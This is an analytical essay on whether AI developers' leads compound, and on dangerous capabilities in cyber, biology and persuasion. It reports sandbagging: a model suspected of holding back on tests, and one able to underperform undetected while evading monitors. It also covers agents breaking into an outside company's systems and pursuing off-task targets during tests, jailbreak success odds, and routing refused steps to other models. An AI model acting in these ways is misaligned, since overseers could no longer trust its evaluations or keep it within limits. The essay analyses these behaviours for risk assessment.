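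Weak links could also mean that a developer far ahead in coding shows no general lead for years and then gains one quickly. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) explains that when tasks depend strongly on one another, most of the gains from automation arrive late, as the last bottlenecks are removed. In the two-step example, a specialist that made coding almost instant would become only twice as fast overall. If it then made judgment ten times faster, it would become 20 times as fast as it was at the start.

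### Limits from computing power

Experiments need chips as well as code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and 10% into final training runs. If researchers are already waiting for chips, writing code faster mostly adds to the experiments waiting to run. OpenAI lists computing power as a limit on progress that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

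In August, new security rules at OpenAI restricted work with Astra, its most capable class of model, and the computing power that the analysed projects used for Astra fell by 59% in a week. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI's researchers had other uses for the chips almost immediately, which suggests that they were short of chips more than of ideas.

Better algorithms may need more computing power to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research by Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms would bring no further gain until the developer had more chips. The developer with the most chips could then overtake the one with the best coding model.

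METR saw no evidence at Anthropic of bottlenecks large enough to stop capabilities from accelerating further. This is the strongest counterevidence, but, according to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was.

### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues combine these effects in one condition. They ask when progress would keep speeding up even if a developer's staff and computing power stayed the same, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if

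r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%. Research effort combines people, AI agents and chips for experiments. The term e is how much research effort rises when a model gains one ECI point, and c is the number of ECI points a developer gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

The past relationship between computing power and ECI scores gives an estimate of 6.5 for c. The value of r is set at 1, because algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year while research effort has probably grown at a similar rate. With these values, the condition holds if e is above 1/6.5, meaning that each ECI point adds more than about 15% to research effort.

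To estimate e, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from a time when studies had not shown that AI made engineers faster, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 ECI points higher. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so each point raised productivity by about 9%, well below the threshold. This estimate is probably too high, because they consider the fourfold gain an overestimate. The staff were also describing Mythos Preview, which beat Opus 4.8 on most government tests, so the gain should probably be spread over more than 16 points. But they think e is rising.

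The same condition determines whether a lead in AI research widens. Suppose two developers have equal staff and computing power, and one has a coding model that permanently gives it 10% more research effort. With r = 1, its algorithms end up 10% more efficient, which adds about 0.6 ECI points (6.5 × the natural logarithm of 1.1). If each point adds 9% to research effort, those 0.6 points add about another 0.36, which add another 0.21, and so on. The total levels off at about 1.5 points.

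| Research effort gained per ECI point | Eventual overall lead from a 10% research advantage | Equivalent at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 points | 2 weeks |
| 5% | 0.9 points | 3 weeks |
| 9% | 1.5 points | 6 weeks |
| 12% | 2.8 points | 10 weeks |
| 14% | 6.9 points | 26 weeks |
| 15.4% or more | No limit | No limit |

A moderate advantage in AI research gives a small, stable overall lead at the 9% estimate. The same advantage gives a half-year lead close to the threshold, and a lead that keeps growing beyond it. The calculation assumes that rivals never copy the leader's methods, so real leads would probably be smaller. The value of e matters more than anything else in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no direct evidence for it.

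METR's later findings could raise e. If research effort doubled between Mythos 5 and Anthropic's newest internal model, as individual productivity supposedly did, the feedback would pass the threshold as long as the newer model scored less than about five ECI points above Mythos 5. But individual productivity is only one part of research effort, and the productivity figures are informal self-reports.

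The doubling of Anthropic's pace doesn't show that the threshold has been crossed either. Self-sustaining acceleration requires progress to speed up with inputs held constant, but inputs have been growing quickly. OpenAI, for example, reported in July that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Some of the speed-up may come from using far more AI labour rather than better AI.

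Two of the paper's nine authors write in a research note from METR (2026) that their calibration is a very loose first draft and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The philosopher Toby Ord gives a different reason to expect growth to fall short of an explosion. Each round of the loop takes time, because a developer has to train a new model before using it for research. Ord shows that growth can't shoot up towards infinity unless this time shrinks rapidly towards zero, although it can still be faster than exponential.

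### Has a coding lead become a general lead?

Anthropic is the obvious test case. In December 2025, its published scores were ahead of OpenAI's only in coding. By late November 2026, it ranked first on Artificial Analysis's overall index and had caught up in mathematics. This is roughly what the compounding argument would lead us to expect, with checkable domains improving first. Anthropic still did not lead in images, video or general chat.

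Part of Anthropic's rise on that index is probably due to the greater weight given to agentic tasks since June rather than to better models. The gain in mathematics is better evidence of improvement because it comes from separate tests.

OpenAI's record is harder to reconcile with strong compounding in Anthropic's favour. In February 2026, the two companies' best models were 0.3 points apart on the ECI. If Anthropic had then progressed 1.9 times as fast as a rival that kept to the usual 14 points a year, it would have gained about 5 points on that rival by July. Epoch AI's estimates for July instead put Anthropic somewhere between slightly behind OpenAI and 1.4 points ahead. OpenAI may have accelerated as well, or much of Anthropic's gain may be in models it has not released. The scores are also too uncertain to rule out a 5-point lead completely.

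A large jump in the spring had a similar outcome. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated that Anthropic made at least half a year's normal progress in two months with Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the same month, and in U.S. government tests neither model was better at everything.

Google had its clearest strengths in chat and video and was about 8 ECI points behind Anthropic in August. If a coding lead compounded quickly, Google should have fallen further behind. Instead, it briefly took first place on Artificial Analysis's index in November. Coding may still matter, because Google's new model was also strong in front-end design, and Google may have raised its general level partly by improving at coding.

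Ideas also spread between companies. McCandlish worries that publishing the details would help others go faster, which implies that at least part of Anthropic's advantage is knowledge rivals could use. Staff who change jobs could take some of it with them, and competitors can guess some of the rest from what a company releases.

About a year of data on one coding specialist and two main rivals is too little to separate the effect of coding from that of money, chips or a good training run. The data fit weak compounding better than a runaway lead, but they would also fit strong compounding that began only recently and inside the companies. Anthropic plans to give embedded outside evaluators regular access to its internal data. If OpenAI and Google gave evaluators the same access, the evaluators could check whether the developer with the best internal coding model also progresses fastest in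 other domains, and whether it still does several model generations later.

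## Cyber, biology and persuasion: where one strong ability can be enough

A lead in coding matters mostly because it could spread to other domains, but a lead in hacking, biological weapons or persuasion can matter even if it never spreads. Someone who wants to break into a bank needs only one model that can do it, even if that model is poor at other tasks and every other company's model would fail.

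This kind of risk depends on the highest score in the domain among the models an attacker can get, not on the average. Suppose an attack works only with a model that scores at least 80 on some cyber test. If five developers' models all score 60, nobody can carry out the attack. If one scores 90 and the other four score 30, the average falls from 60 to 42, but the attack becomes possible. Averaging across domains can mislead in the same way, since a model that scores 90 in cyber and 30 in four other domains also averages 42.

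A specialist model may also be more worrying than the overall leader. In early November 2026, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work that a ranking of general models would leave out. BusinessToday's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of the weaknesses in a test where it could not see the source code, more than OpenAI's general flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

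### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Developers already judge the most dangerous domains separately. They use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two, High and Critical. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A Critical model could open up new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well.

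OpenAI rates each model in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement. It chose these areas because severe harm is plausible and measurable, AI would add something new, and the damage would be sudden or impossible to undo. There is no total score, so a weak result in biology can't offset a strong one in cyber. The table combines the ratings in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 with those in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

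| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Critical | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | High | High |

On 1 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical in any area. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

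OpenAI's evidence was mostly about finding and exploiting flaws. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, on which CAISI had measured Anthropic's Mythos Preview at 57% in the summer. Because ExploitBench's answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

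### Why the thresholds don't line up

Anthropic had held back a cyber model almost five months earlier. Epoch AI writes that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that, when it announced the model in April, it also started Project Glasswing, a programme worth over $100 million to secure critical software. Someone relying only on OpenAI's labels would date the first extremely dangerous cyber model to September.

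It is unclear whether Mythos Preview would have met OpenAI's Critical conditions. It found subtle bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested software, and two security companies noticed that it could combine minor flaws into a serious attack. That sounds close to the first condition, but on curl, one of the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, it found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. OpenAI's conditions also leave a lot to judgment, because they don't specify how many systems count as "many" or what standard makes a target "hardened".

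Morris and colleagues note that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all look for sudden jumps in cyber skill and in skills relevant to weapons of mass destruction. But each company writes its own definitions and runs most of its own tests, so the companies' labels can't be ranked against each other. A shared test such as CyScenarioBench is more useful for that because its results are comparable between companies. In June, Mythos 5 raised Anthropic's best score on it from 29.2% to 36.7%.

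Some ratings also reflect doubt more than a finding. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It concluded that the model had reached that level more than three weeks later. A cautious company will therefore label a model sooner than a less cautious one with the same evidence.

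Like an old benchmark, a threshold can also become too easy to distinguish between models. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Cyber are all rated Critical, OpenAI's highest level. thezvi reports that AISI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at the frontier in cyber, while the security firm Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. The rating would be the same in either case, and he suggests testing for a higher level.

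### Who can use the strongest cyber models

OpenAI, like Anthropic, has restricted who can use its strongest cyber model. GPT-6 Cyber, which researchers used to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox, went first to selected security partners and company security teams. About two weeks later, OpenAI made GPT-6.2 generally available. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* describes GPT-6.2's cyber abilities as comparable to GPT-6 Cyber's and concludes that banks must assume attackers have the same tools as the banks' defenders.

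PYMNTS's conclusion goes too far, because the public doesn't get the same behaviour as approved users. OpenAI planned to offer the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cyber refusals only to a small group that it approves separately. Everyone else has to get past the refusals to use the same ability, but the refusals are imperfect. On OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving forbidden help), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

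If each attempt independently had an 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries. The real chance is probably lower for most people, since OpenAI monitors accounts and applies stricter refusals to those it considers risky. But OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 resisted jailbreaks less well at first, and adjusted its refusals before release.

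So a company can have the strongest cyber model and add little danger if it keeps the model away from attackers. A weaker model with poor safeguards may be more dangerous. Open-weight models are the extreme case because nobody can withdraw them after release, although they were several months behind in government cyber tests.

### A biology trial with real laboratory work

Biology has no equivalent of Epoch AI's cyber index for ranking developers. The best evidence on whether AI helps novices do dangerous laboratory work is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

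From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a common research virus. The researchers mainly measured how many people finished the three core tasks.

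Four people in the AI group finished (5.2%), as did five in the internet group (6.6%). We can learn almost nothing from a difference of one person. The trial's designers had assumed that 40.4% of the AI group and 18.8% of the internet group would finish. With so few successes, the trial was much less sensitive than planned, and would have missed a doubling of the odds about two times in three.

There were signs of a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is less reliable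 than one planned in advance.

The AI group could switch between or combine models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These models lacked the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The trial therefore tested something close to the combined frontier of mid-2025, and it can't show which company's model helped most. This is the right design for judging danger, since a real novice could also use several companies' models.

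Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model. Models also gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials in one of the tasks, a weakness that newer models may not share. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available only on the 28th day, and by August 2026 the leading models scored about 12 points higher on Epoch AI's overall index. The trial also did not test experts, who are better placed to spot a wrong answer.

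Tests of newer models have given conflicting results. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High in biology and has begun preparing for a Critical model. According to thezvi, GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly lower than GPT-6 Astra on the tests for the High level and made small progress on those for the Critical level. Among the outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio's results were mixed. Two leading experts thought the model was weak at coming up with threats.

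thezvi's best explanation is that the model recognised the tests and held back. There is some basis for this suspicion. In OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when researchers pushed it to evade their monitors. But this was an experiment in which OpenAI asked for the behaviour, and the outside testers may simply have measured different skills. If thezvi is right, though, a developer's lead in biology could exist without showing up in its scores.

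### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with people who try to change minds as a job or hobby, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations in total. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI trying to persuade them. They didn't know which they were talking to. The researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

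| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with AI in the same experiment, while the other rows use AI's average over three experiments. The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. Coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

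In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

The AI was more persuasive than the debaters mostly because it said more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Slowing it down cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

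Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new gift. The participants were paid to talk to strangers for a median of 14 minutes, which a real campaign would struggle to arrange.

The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6 from Anthropic, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, Grok 4.20 from xAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google. They tested no models from Meta or from any Chinese company. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the best, so they used it for the donation experiment. This is some evidence that Anthropic led in persuasion in early 2026. It is weak evidence about who led in late 2026, because all six models now have successors and Google's was already old during the experiments.

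Any lead in persuasion may also be hard to keep. If the advantage comes from writing many claims quickly, every developer's model has most of it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that exposure usually varies much more than persuasiveness, so the number of people a system reaches may matter more than how well it argues. A developer whose chatbot is part of a social network or has hundreds of millions of users could have more influence than the one with the most persuasive model.

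OpenAI has no threshold for persuasion. Under its 2025 framework, it addresses persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The GPT-6.2 card still covers only the three areas in the table above.

### Peaks against floor

Morris and colleagues argue that a model's floor, the level of general ability it reaches across all tasks, matters as much as its highest peak. They measure both peaks and floor against people, as they do jaggedness.

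A model with one very strong ability and little understanding of context could cause accidents, for example by pursuing a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the obedient clay creature of Jewish legend. But a model with serious weaknesses still needs people to make up for them, so it is less likely to escape human control than an equally strong model with more even abilities. Complex harms such as a biological attack also require a combination of reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge. Improvement in a model's weakest abilities is therefore a warning sign in itself, and Morris and colleagues expect it to make dangerous new strengths more likely.

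They present these as arguments and call for research to test them. The arguments imply that their jaggedness index can't measure danger by itself. The index could rise because a model has gained a dangerous ability, or fall because the model has filled the gaps that kept it dependent on people. Anyone using the index to assess safety would also need the model's full capability profile.

The accident argument has fairly good support in cyber. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face, while taking the ExploitGym test. OpenAI later built a simulation from the test's hardest tasks and added tempting targets outside the task. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra, the better hacker, never did. A more skilled model can therefore be better at staying within limits, and peak hacking skill alone didn't determine the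 danger.

I would not put much weight on the zero, because OpenAI ran the test itself and thezvi describes Astra as highly aware of when it is being evaluated. Even a tiny failure rate also adds up over many runs. BusinessToday reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its limits 99.93% of the time in a similar test, which would mean about seven violations in 10,000 runs.

Cyber also shows how improving one ability can make a whole attack possible. An attacker has to find a weakness and then build something that exploits it. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses, and that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in exploiting them. When a model can already do the other steps, improving the weakest one can turn it from a helpful assistant into a system that attacks on its own. This may partly explain why progress on whole attacks looks so sudden. Engadget's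 *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at AISI's newest simulated network and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

In the biology trial, by contrast, most people never completed all the steps. The models could write step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often got genetic sequences wrong, and participants still had to do everything by hand. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the claim that complex harms need several skills at once, and at least one of the missing skills was the participants' rather than the models'.

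Persuasion is the exception. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that is very persuasive but often wrong, and the experiments show that such a model would lose little by being wrong. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded people about equally well, and the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied to them. Inaccuracy doesn't limit the harm here, so strong persuasive ability can be enough even if the model's other abilities are weak.

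### Split leads: a check or more danger

If different companies lead in different dangerous domains, they might keep one another in check, or there might just be more places where something can go wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues worry that power could concentrate in whoever can afford the best persuasive systems, such as governments, large companies and well-funded campaigns. Power could also go to the companies that build the systems, even if every campaign has equal access, because a supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for.

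Having several strong suppliers should help with the second of these. A campaign that one company turns away could go to another with a nearly equal model, so no single company could silence one side of a debate. But this is also a problem for safety, because people who are refused help with fraud or disinformation can go to another company too. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that cheap persuasion could help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals.

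In cyber, the case for a single careful leader is that it gives defenders time. Anthropic's restricted release in April let companies look for weaknesses in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. According to Epoch AI, the number of serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 major organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic's offer of up to $100 million in credits probably explains part of that rise. The head start lasted about five months, until OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to ordinary customers, with safeguards, on 3 September. OpenAI's progress ended the head start regardless of what Anthropic did with its own model.

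A calculation shows when it is safer for different companies to lead in different abilities. Suppose there are two dangerous abilities, and any company with one or both has a 5% chance each year of losing control of all the dangerous abilities it has, through theft, a jailbreak or an accident.

| Who has the abilities | Chance that at least one gets out | Chance that both get out |
|---|---|---|
| One company has both | 5% | 5% |
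| Two companies have one each | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Three companies have both | 14.3% | 14.3% |

Splitting the abilities between two companies nearly doubles the chance that at least one gets out, but makes it 20 times less likely that both do. The split is therefore more dangerous where one strong ability is enough, as in persuasion, and much safer where an attacker needs several together, as Morris and colleagues expect for biological attacks. The calculation assumes that the companies' failures are independent, but they may not be, since one jailbreak technique could work on several models.

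The third row is probably closest to the situation in 2026, because abilities tend to rise together and the leading companies are not far apart. According to thezvi, Epoch AI's index had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra nearly tied in November. So neither company is likely to be strong in one dangerous domain and harmless in the others. In that case, each additional company at the frontier is another place the same abilities could leak from, and the separation of abilities that makes the second row attractive doesn't exist.

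Even when dangerous skills really are split between different companies' models, the split helps only while access is restricted. A user with accounts at two companies can give each model the steps it does best, as participants in the biology trial were free to do and as systems like Sakana AI's Fugu do automatically. They can also take a step that one model refuses to another that accepts it. A company that checks only its own model for a dangerous combination of skills could miss a combination that its customers have assembled from two companies' models.
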